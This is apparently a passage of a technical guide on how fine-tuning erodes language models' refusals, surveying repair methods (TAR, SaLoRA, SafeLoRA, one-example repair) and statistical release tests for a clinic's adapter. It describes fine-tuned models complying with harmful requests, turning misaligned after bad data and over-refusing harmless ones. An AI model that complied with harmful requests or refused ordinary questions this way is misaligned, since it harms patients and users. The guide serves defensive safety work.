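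Careless data written by people seems much less dangerous than these artificial datasets. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real code with security flaws, poor answers to mathematics problems, and a set of broken or unsuitable questions and answers. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these were also incoherent, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The researchers don't rule out a real effect from more clearly malicious human data.

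Five wrong labels among the clinic's 50 would be 10% of the data, below the levels that misaligned GPT-4o. Honest mistakes in both directions also don't resemble a reckless character's advice. But the absolute numbers are hard to compare, because a quarter of 6,000 examples is 1,500, and none of these studies varied the number of wrong examples separately from their share. A short run is only limited reassurance, because the models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 steps, and the clinic's runs take up to 50.

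An adapter that drafts replies needs more care, especially if another language model wrote the training replies and repeated the same kind of bad advice. Checking a random sample of the training replies takes little time. If a quarter of them are wrong, a reader who can recognise every error has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one among 20. If 5% are wrong, the reader needs to check 59 for a 95% chance, as in the test for missed emergencies. A clinician should do the checking, because subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

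## Preserving and repairing safety behaviour

A developer can train a model in advance so that it is less likely to lose its refusals when it is adapted. The clinic can also adapt the model more carefully or repair it afterwards. In experiments, careful training and quick repairs have both recovered much of the lost behaviour with little loss of task performance. But no method works reliably across models, and a refusal score may rise only because the model also refuses harmless questions.

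Preserving and repairing safety behaviour matters least for the clinic's triage adapter, because it only chooses among four labels and can't write a harmful answer. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about the adapter that drafts replies.

### Rehearsing the fine-tuning in advance

TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrows MAML's two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps, to simulate what a later user might do. The outer loop measures how safe the copy still is and adjusts the starting weights θ to make it safer. In simplified form, the objective is:

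minimise G(θ) + λ × average of S(θ − α∇L(θ))

Here L is the loss of a simulated fine-tuning task, S is the safety loss after the simulated step, and G preserves the model's general abilities. The constant λ balances these terms.

Suppose refusals depend on a single weight that works best at 10, and each step of fine-tuning shrinks it by a fifth. Ordinary alignment training leaves the weight at 10, and one step of fine-tuning lowers it to 8. Two-loop training that simulates one step of fine-tuning leaves the weight at 12.5, so the same step lowers it to 10. But after ten steps the two weights are about 1.1 and 1.3, so the simulation has made almost no difference. Training can protect refusals in a real model in many more ways, but that protection can still fail when fine-tuning is longer than the simulation or different from it.

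*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared many defences using its software, SafeTune. TAR and six other methods barely did better than ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over to other model families. The comparison isn't quite fair to TAR, because SafeTune ran it in place of ordinary fine-tuning, while TAR is meant for developers to use before they release a model. The paper also cites findings that light fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that a safeguard had suppressed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences applied at one stage rarely protect against threats from another.

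A related method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal states during alignment training so that it learns to tolerate such changes. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, tested it with about 300 safety examples. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 41.1% of harmful requests with Vaccine and 11.7% without it. They suspect 300 examples were too few.

Two-loop training needs as much memory as MAML, so only a developer with a large computing budget can use it. A clinic that downloads a model protected this way should still test its own adapter as thoroughly as it would with an unprotected model.

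### Choosing the training data

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, select training examples from a large pool. The user supplies a few target examples that define the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For a small weight change Δ, the method estimates two quantities:

- improvement on the task: −g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the task loss
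- drift on the reference prompts: ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how much each direction of change affects the model's answers to them

The method looks for the change Δ that gives the largest improvement while staying within a drift budget and a size limit. When both limits bind, the best Δ is proportional to −(F + λI)⁻¹g. A tighter drift budget means a smaller λ.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, F is 25 for the first and 1 for the second, and −g is (4, 3). A step of length 1 in the direction of −g is (0.8, 0.6), which improves the task by 5 and causes a drift of 8.2. With λ = 1, the best step of the same length is (0.10, 0.99), which improves the task by 3.4 and causes a drift of 0.6. SAFE-DRIFT then picks the examples whose combined gradients come closest to this step.

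In a medical test with OLMo 2 7B, the method chose a quarter of 2,000 exam questions for training. Accuracy on a different medical exam rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 points for four other selection methods, but a truthfulness score fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3. The trade-off was milder in programming, where the method improved performance almost as much as random selection did.

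Jung and colleagues measured bias, truthfulness and knowledge in these tests, but not refusals. They point out that the method can't protect behaviour missing from the reference set. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues criticise selection methods that judge examples one at a time. They instead compare the whole training set with safe and harmful reference data.

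The clinic has only 50 messages, which is too few to select from. A company with messages from hundreds of clinics could use SAFE-DRIFT and include harmful requests in the reference set.

### Mixing in safety examples

The clinic can add harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal, to its training data to train the model to refuse such requests while it learns the task. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred such examples made fine-tuned models safer.

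Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) compared this with several alternatives in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two instruction datasets and counted any answer to a harmful request as harmful compliance unless it contained a standard refusal phrase. The table also gives a conversation score out of 10 from a judge model.

| Method | Dolly, harmful compliance | Dolly, conversation | Alpaca, harmful compliance | Alpaca, conversation |
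|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Better settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

A-GEM uses the safety examples to correct each training step. If the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), they conflict on the second weight, so a step that helps the task would raise the safety loss. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and leaves (3, 0). A-GEM protected refusals best but also lowered the conversation scores most. On harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, the model's score fell from 80.5% to 67.6%.

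*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) objects to methods that add an average safety loss to the task loss and proposes limiting the rate of safety failures instead. An average can hide serious failures. A model with a loss of 0.1 on 98 harmful requests and 5 on two others averages 0.198, so it scores slightly better than a model with a loss of 0.2 on all 100.

These experiments used thousands of training examples, so they don't show how many safety examples to add to a set of 40 messages. Adding five to ten refusals would be a reasonable first attempt. The clinic should add at least as many good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse worried parents.

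### How much of the loss comes from poor settings?

Kim and colleagues argue that the loss of refusals is often caused by poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Lower learning rates, larger batches and accumulating gradients over several batches before each step all helped in their experiments. On Dolly, the best settings cut harmful compliance by more than two-thirds and also raised the conversation score. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an aligned model, refusals disappeared well before general ability did. This suggests that large, poorly controlled updates put refusals at particular risk.

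They reduced harmful compliance further with an exponential moving average, a running average of the model's weights during training:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The results in the table use η = 0.25, but the formula as printed doesn't explain them. It gives the newest weights 75% of the total, so after ten steps the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average, too little to hold the model near its starting point. Anyone using the method should check what the code does.

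Other results support only part of the argument. Better settings cut harmful compliance on one set of requests from 63.5% to 13.3% in a Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi model, but substantial harmful compliance remained. The training data mattered at least as much as the settings. Llama-2 complied with 0.0% to 0.2% of harmful requests after training on ORCA, another general instruction dataset.

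Seth and colleagues used one LoRA recipe for all their models and got very different results with different data. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics | Dolly | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −39.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −44.2 | −15.7 |
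| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −26.4 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −31.1 | Not tested |

Training settings can't explain differences between datasets when those settings are the same. But neither Seth and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the damage they found. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains ability. Such limits can exist even if most developers are far from reaching them.

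The evidence suggests that poor training settings cause much of the avoidable loss of safety behaviour, and that the amount of avoidable loss depends on the data. For the clinic, a lower learning rate is the easiest change. Larger batches are less attractive because LoRA tends to learn less well with them.

### Keeping the adapter away from refusals

SaLoRA, the method that Li, Si and colleagues propose, limits what an adapter can change. It starts by recording each layer's outputs for several hundred harmful requests with their refusals. Singular value decomposition then finds the 32 strongest directions in those outputs. If the columns of U are these directions, the adapted layer computes:

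Wx + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

The matrix I − UUᵀ removes the adapter's output along those directions. For example, if a layer has two outputs and refusals depend on the first, an adapter output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The full method also initializes A and B from directions that matter for the new task, and adjusts W to keep the model's initial outputs the same.

Li and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca at several ranks. For three of the models at rank 16, the table gives the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers. It includes SafeLoRA, which repairs an ordinary adapter after training.

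| Model | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA needed seven minutes of preparation for a three-hour training run. It averaged 62.9% on eight tests of common sense, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. But without the special starting values for A and B, it did worse than LoRA.

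SaLoRA's safety results may be too optimistic. The researchers built U from 70% of a collection of harmful requests and tested the models on the other 30%. Requests from one collection tend to resemble one another, so SaLoRA might protect less well against other kinds of harmful requests. The experiments also don't show whether SaLoRA makes models refuse more harmless requests.

### SafeLoRA's projection

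SafeLoRA compares an aligned model with its base model. The difference between their weights, V = W_aligned − W_base, shows what alignment training changed. SafeLoRA assumes that an adapter is safest when it moves the weights in the same directions as alignment training did, so it projects the adapter onto those directions.

The derivation is easiest with a single direction v. The projection of an update d is the multiple cv that lies closest to d. To find it, minimise the squared distance |d − cv|². Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives:

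c = (v·d)/(v·v)

Suppose the base weights are (1, 1) and the aligned weights are (4, 5), so v is (3, 4). An adapter that adds (2, 1) has c = (6 + 4)/25 = 0.4, so its projection onto v is (1.2, 1.6) and the repair removes (0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.89, so the repair keeps most of the update. An adapter that adds (2, −1) has c = 0.08 and a projection of (0.24, 0.32). The cosine similarity for this update is 0.18, so the repair would remove nearly all of it. Comparisons of this kind can show which layers to repair.

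For whole matrices, the same derivation gives the projected update V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀBA when VᵀV is invertible. But if V is square and invertible, this reduces to BA, so the projection has no effect. A practical version therefore has to favour the directions that alignment training changed most.

*AsFT* offers some support for SafeLoRA's assumption. Moving a model's weights along the difference between aligned and unaligned models preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly reduced safety. But alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V contains much more than safety. Li and colleagues add that SafeLoRA is sensitive to its settings and needs the base model, which some developers don't release. In their tests, SafeLoRA removed only part of the damage.

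### Does safety have directions of its own?

SaLoRA and SafeLoRA both rely on the assumption that safety can be separated from other abilities by direction. Ponkshe and colleagues dispute this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026). According to Seth and colleagues, Ponkshe's team found that no linear method can cleanly separate the weight changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. In the example above, the projection might remove a part, (0.8, −0.6), that the new task needs, and keep a part that still weakens refusals.

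Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, report results that fit this objection. After ordinary fine-tuning, manipulative prompts succeeded against a Llama-2 model 53.8% of the time. Freezing the 10% of weights most important for safety lowered the rate to 34.0%, and freezing half of all the weights lowered it only to 18.4%. They then rewrote the weights in new coordinates built from the model's responses to harmful requests. Freezing 10% of these coordinates lowered the rate to 14.7%. This suggests that safety is spread across many individual weights but is more concentrated in some combinations of them.

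Some repairs can still help when the directions overlap. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. But because of the overlap, a repair will usually recover only part of the lost behaviour or reduce some of the model's abilities.

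*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method meant to limit that cost by acting mainly on harmful requests. SPECTRA strengthens, in the fine-tuned model, the hidden-state direction that triggers refusals in the original model. It does so in proportion to how closely a layer's output resembles that layer's outputs for harmful requests, so harmless messages should cause little change. Chhabra and colleagues tested it on medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2 and Gemma 2, and report much better refusals with almost no increase in over-refusal. It requires the original model and a set of harmful requests, but no further training.

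### Repair with a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired the safety behaviour of fine-tuned models by training them on one more example, a request to get around system security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. An optimisation procedure had selected this example from 256 candidates. They showed it to the model ten times at a learning rate of 0.00002.

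The table shows harmful compliance for three models that first learned to summarise conversations.

| Model | Before training | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The repair also worked after training on mathematics and database queries, and scores on the three tasks fell by at most 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report similar recoveries for Llama-2 and for models trained on deliberately harmful data. GPT-4.1's harmful compliance fell from 12.4% to zero, but OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. The Llama-2 repair took about a minute on one chip, while the only other method that reached zero took almost two and a half hours.

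Zhang and colleagues examined the gradients to explain why one example is enough. The gradient of a refusal example lies mostly in a few directions, and the strongest of these point almost opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. Different refusals would then push the model in much the same direction, and a few steps would have a large effect. This raises the concern that a push towards refusing could also affect harmless requests.

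The tests only partly measure whether the repair causes over-refusal. Scores for general knowledge and conversation stayed the same, so the models didn't start to refuse everything. But the tests didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the ones a clinic most needs its model to answer. A clinic that tries this repair should measure over-refusal before and after.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied more of the same training to models that had already learned to reason step by step, by training a rank-4 adapter on refusals. They argue that limiting the weight changes during reasoning training doesn't work, because learning to reason takes large changes. The two models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, became almost as safe as after full fine-tuning on the same refusals and kept nearly all their reasoning ability.

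### A clinical case

Seth and colleagues tested several repairs on a clinical assistant they had made by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The training hardly changed the model's accuracy on medical exam questions, but it lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. The model began to answer questions about making illegal drugs.

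The simplest repair was task arithmetic. The researchers gave a copy of the original model extra safety training, subtracted the original weights from the copy's, and added a fraction of this difference to the clinical model. RESTA is another repair of this kind. SafeMerge changes only the layers whose weights have moved away from the safety directions.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam | Repair time |
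|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | None |
| Clinical model | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | None |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMerge gave the best balance between safety and accuracy. It recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and almost three-quarters on AdvBench, and exam accuracy returned to its original level. In one case, the clinical model had avoided a question about forging a prescription, and the repaired model clearly refused it. The repair helped more with some of the researchers' own 18 test questions than with others.

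The results depended heavily on the strength of the repair. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength badly damaged both safety and clinical skill, cutting refusals to 13.5% and exam accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The repair times are a little misleading because they leave out the extra safety training and the search for a suitable strength.

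Seth and colleagues also compared three approaches on models trained for other tasks. SafeGrad corrects conflicting gradients during training, much as A-GEM does, and NPO trains a finished model away from harmful answers. These are the average refusal rates across the seven sets of harmful requests:

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
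| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough when the damage was small, and methods that needed more compute did better when it was large. But many of the repaired models refused more often than the original. They may have become safer, or they may simply refuse more of everything, and the table doesn't show which. Each figure comes from a single run.

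### What the clinic should try first

Seth and colleagues recommend starting from what the user can access. Someone who controls the training should change the training, and someone who has only the finished model should start with a quick repair. The clinic controls its own training, so the cheapest order for its reply-drafting adapter is probably this:

1. Measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in the original model and in the adapted one. If neither has risen noticeably, leave the adapter alone.
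2. Train again with a lower learning rate or fewer passes. This costs a few minutes and needs no extra data.
3. Add a few refusals to the training data, along with good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming.
4. Try the one-example repair, which doesn't need the base model. If a suitable safety difference is available, try SafeMerge or task arithmetic too, starting at a low strength.
5. Use SaLoRA if the clinic expects to train many adapters, since it takes more work to set up but protects each one during training.
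6. If harmful compliance is still too high, go back to examples in the prompt or choose another model.

After each change, staff should repeat both the reply-quality tests and the safety tests. They should use one set of requests to choose the strength of a repair and a separate set for the final check. They should repeat the whole procedure for each new adapter, because Seth and colleagues leave open whether a repair survives further fine-tuning.

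## Testing an adapted model before release

The clinic needs a reliable measure of harmful compliance to choose among these repairs or decide that it needs none. A different set of test requests, judge model or training seed can reverse the result of a safety test. The clinic can avoid most of these errors by comparing the exact adapter it will release with the original model on the same requests, and by having people read some of the answers. In the EU, a clinic that fine-tunes a model will almost never have the legal duties of a model developer, but it may be responsible for the system it builds around the model.

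### Meaningless answers that count as harmful

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. For each model and dataset, they tried four combinations of rank and layers and saved the adapter after each of five passes through the data. They then sent the adapted models 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, to classify the answers.

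Two of the datasets have very short answers, a single letter for ARC's science questions and true or false for BoolQ's. After training on them, some models answered harmful requests in the same way. When asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one Llama model replied "FALSE".

Llama Guard labelled many of these unhelpful one-letter replies unsafe. After training on ARC, the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety, probably because its training data contained nothing like one-letter replies. A developer who saw only these rates might try to fix the model's refusals, when the problem is that it can no longer hold a conversation.

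A judge that checks only for useful help would make the opposite mistake. It would pass a model that replies "C" to everything, without showing whether the model would still refuse if a different prompt got it to write full sentences again.

The clinic's triage adapter also gives very short answers, so a standard refusal test is a poor measure of its safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the task. The clinic could write messages about overdoses, self-harm and threats to others, including some in which the patient insists that nothing is wrong, and check that the adapter labels each one correctly.

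For models that write longer answers, the researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, as measured by another language model (GPT-2 in their study). An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of 20, and an average loss of 7 gives about 1,100, which usually means the text is nonsense. Endlessly repetitive text can still get a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The clinic should therefore also count very short answers and read a few dozen.

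### Different requests, judges and stopping points

The measured safety of an adapted model can depend heavily on the requests used to test it. After training on GSM8K's mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer unsafe answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, but more on 500 requests from another collection, BeaverTails. The same judge scored both tests, so a developer who used only one collection could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

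The labels on the requests can also be wrong. GPT-4o selected the 500 BeaverTails requests as clearly harmful. When the researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with 78.

Judges can also give different results because they measure different things. SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether an answer helps with the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the answer is unsafe. An answer can help without being unsafe, for instance by explaining a risk in general terms. In models trained on Alpaca, compliance rates were usually higher than rates of unsafe answers. For the smallest Llama model, unsafe answers became less common between the first and fifth passes, while compliance became more common.

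Most models became less safe during the first one or two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models gave unsafe answers about as often as before training. The cause is unknown. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same research group, reports instead that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising through five passes. That study used SORRY-Bench's judge, which may explain part of the difference.

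The clinic shouldn't count on a recovery in any case, because its training would end well before the point at which those models began to recover. Its longest run takes 50 steps, while one pass through ARC's 2,201 training questions takes about 138 steps in batches of 16.

### Luck in training and in sampling

Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the models at two temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, it picks tokens at random, and less probable ones become more likely to be chosen.

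At a temperature of 0.7, Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models comply more often on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Across seeds, the Llama results at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have reached the wrong conclusion about the effect of temperature.

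The same adapter can give different results when a developer repeats a test. One Llama model, asked twice to insult foreign students, scolded the user the first time and wrote racist abuse the second. Scores generally varied more between repeated tests after fine-tuning than before, so a test large enough to measure the original model precisely may be too small for the adapted one.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and the most toxic ones became much worse. Llama complied more often after the same training, but the toxicity of its answers changed less.

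One of their experiments could help the clinic find the cause of a bad result. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, harmful compliance rose far less than when they used the human-written answers. Most of the increase therefore came from the content or style of the human-written answers, rather than from LoRA or the compressed weights. If the clinic's reply-drafting adapter fails a safety test, staff can train another with the same settings on the original model's own drafts. If that adapter passes, they should check the training replies before they change the settings.

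### SafeLoRA tested again

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also retested SafeLoRA, the repair that projects a finished adapter onto the directions that alignment training changed. The table compares ordinary and repaired adapters, each taken from the settings and pass with the best accuracy on the task. These are five of the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and training data | LoRA, accuracy | SafeLoRA, accuracy | LoRA, unsafe answers | SafeLoRA, unsafe answers |
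|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, science with reasoning | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86.9% | 85.9% | 48.7% | 5.8% |

With SafeLoRA, unsafe answers were less common in ten of the 16 combinations, more common in four and practically unchanged in two. Accuracy was lower in 11. On ARC, SafeLoRA made the answers more coherent, which would have removed many of the one-letter replies that the judge had trouble scoring. This probably explains the large improvement there better than refusals do.

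SafeLoRA looks better in another of the researchers' comparisons, but they chose the repaired adapter for having the fewest unsafe answers and the ordinary adapter for its accuracy. The lowest rate of unsafe answers among 20 combinations of settings and passes will also partly reflect luck.

### A release test

The clinic can run the following test on its reply-drafting adapter:

1. Save everything that affects the answers: the adapter file, the version of the base model, the precision of the weights, the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation). Test exactly this combination.
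2. Send the original model the same requests with the same settings. Without this comparison, staff can't know whether a bad answer comes from the adapter.
3. Measure the quality of the replies, their coherence, harmful compliance and over-refusal. Use harmful requests from at least two collections, and add some that fit a clinic.
4. Collect five answers to each request at the temperature the clinic will use. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a single answer has a 10% chance of revealing it and five have a 41% chance. Count the request as answered if any of the five gives real help.
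5. Use two judge models, one for compliance and one for harm. A person who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should read all the disagreements and a random sample of the rest.
6. Decide before the test which results would stop the release.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the base model, the adapter or the system prompt.

A model's responses to harmful and harmless requests need separate scores. Seth and colleagues, for example, leave OR-Bench's harmless requests out of their average refusal rate and report the results on them separately.

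### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose the clinic tests both models on 300 harmful requests and gets these results:

| | Adapted model helps | Adapted model doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Original model helps | 27 | 3 |
| Original model doesn't help | 18 | 252 |

The original model helped with 30 requests (10%) and the adapted model with 45 (15%), a rise of five percentage points. McNemar's test, like the earlier comparison of the adapter with the best prompt, uses only the cases on which the two differ, here 21 requests. The statistic is:

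(18 − 3)² / (18 + 3) = 225/21 = 10.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce 10.7 or more only about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% interval for the rise is:

(18 − 3)/300 ± 1.96 × √(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)²/300)/300 = 5.0 ± 2.9 points

The true rise on requests like these is therefore probably between 2.1 and 7.9 points. If staff had ignored the pairing and compared 30 out of 300 with 45 out of 300 as separate samples, the corresponding statistic would have been only 3.4, and they would have missed the change.

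The formula is an approximation and can mislead when few answers change. Suppose the adapted model newly refuses 12 harmless requests and newly answers four. The statistic is 8²/16 = 4.0, which looks significant. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 7.7% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changed answers, the clinic should use this exact calculation, which most statistics software offers.

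A non-significant result doesn't show that the adapter is safe. If six requests are newly answered and two newly refused, the rise is 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.2. If the clinic has decided to accept a rise of at most two points, this adapter hasn't passed, because the interval extends above two, and staff should test it on more requests.

A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about the true failure rate. If the model helps with none of 300 requests, the 95% upper bound p on the rate at which it would help solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 1.0%. Dividing three by the number of requests gives approximately the same bound. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 requests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to requests similar to those in the test.

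### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and that 1% of the answers are harmful. The share it flags is:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

More than two-thirds of the flagged answers are then false alarms. If staff have measured both error rates by reading a sample, they can work backwards:

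true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the unrounded share of 2.88%, this gives 0.88/88, or 1%. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models' answers, which isn't true when one model has started to write single letters. SORRY-Bench reports good agreement between its judge and human readers, 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure may not hold for the odd answers of an overfitted adapter.

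For one adapter, the amount staff have to read is manageable. Two models that each answer 300 requests five times produce 3,000 answers. If the two judges agree on 98.7% of them, as in Cao and colleagues' LoRA experiments, staff have to read the other 39. At 93.3%, the rate for the fully fine-tuned models, they would have to read about 200. Both judges can also make the same mistake, so staff should read a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

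### Filters, monitoring and withdrawal

A filter is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks the unsafe ones. It keeps working when an adapter weakens the model's own refusals. If the adapted model helps with 7% of harmful requests and the filter blocks 90% of those answers, 0.7% of harmful requests still get a harmful answer. That figure assumes the model and the filter fail independently, but an unusual request may well get past both. The clinic should therefore test the adapted model with and without the filter. It should also count false alarms, since a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of drafts would stop six a day if the clinic handles 300 messages daily.

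A nurse who reads each draft reply to a patient before sending it is a better safeguard than any filter. But nurses may stop reading closely when nearly all the drafts are good, so the clinic still needs regular checks. If 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error and a clinician carefully reads 60 random drafts a week, the chance of finding at least one error is 45% in the first week and 91% within four weeks. Staff should also track how often the model refuses, how often the filter blocks a draft and how much nurses rewrite. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to repeat the release test.

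The clinic should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the adapter, such as a single confirmed dangerous reply. If staff have merged the adapter into the model, they need a copy of the original model ready to load. The replacement will usually be the original model with the best prompt. The clinic should put it through the same safety test before releasing the adapter, because staff won't have time to test it during an incident.

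### One adapter for each user

Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 users a personal adapter. Testing every adapter with five answers to each of 300 requests would produce 1.5 million answers. At 200 tokens per answer and $1 per million tokens, generating them would cost only $300, plus the cost of the judges. The problem is human review, because even if the judges agreed 98.7% of the time, people would have to read 19,500 disagreements.

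Testing only a sample of the adapters leaves too much uncertainty. As with missed emergencies, 59 passes out of 59 would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, so nearly 50 of the 1,000 users could still have an adapter that fails.

A short test for every adapter is a better start. The company could pick 30 harmful requests that the original model always refuses and send them to each new adapter. An adapter that helps with 10% of harmful requests like these has a 96% chance of helping with at least one of the 30. For an adapter that helps with 2%, the chance is only 45%, so the test reliably finds only serious damage.

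False alarms become a serious problem at this scale. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, 45% of perfectly safe adapters will fail at least one of the 30 requests. Requiring a second judge to confirm each failure would cut this to about 1% if the judges' mistakes were independent. The company can then give the full test to the adapters that fail and a random sample of those that pass. Cao and colleagues' probes could help the company decide which adapters to test first.

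Personal adapters also change often, so the company should run the short test automatically each time it retrains one and keep the user's previous adapter in service until the new one passes. It can apply the same rule to adapters generated by a hypernetwork, although testing them would take much longer than generating them.

### What hosted services check

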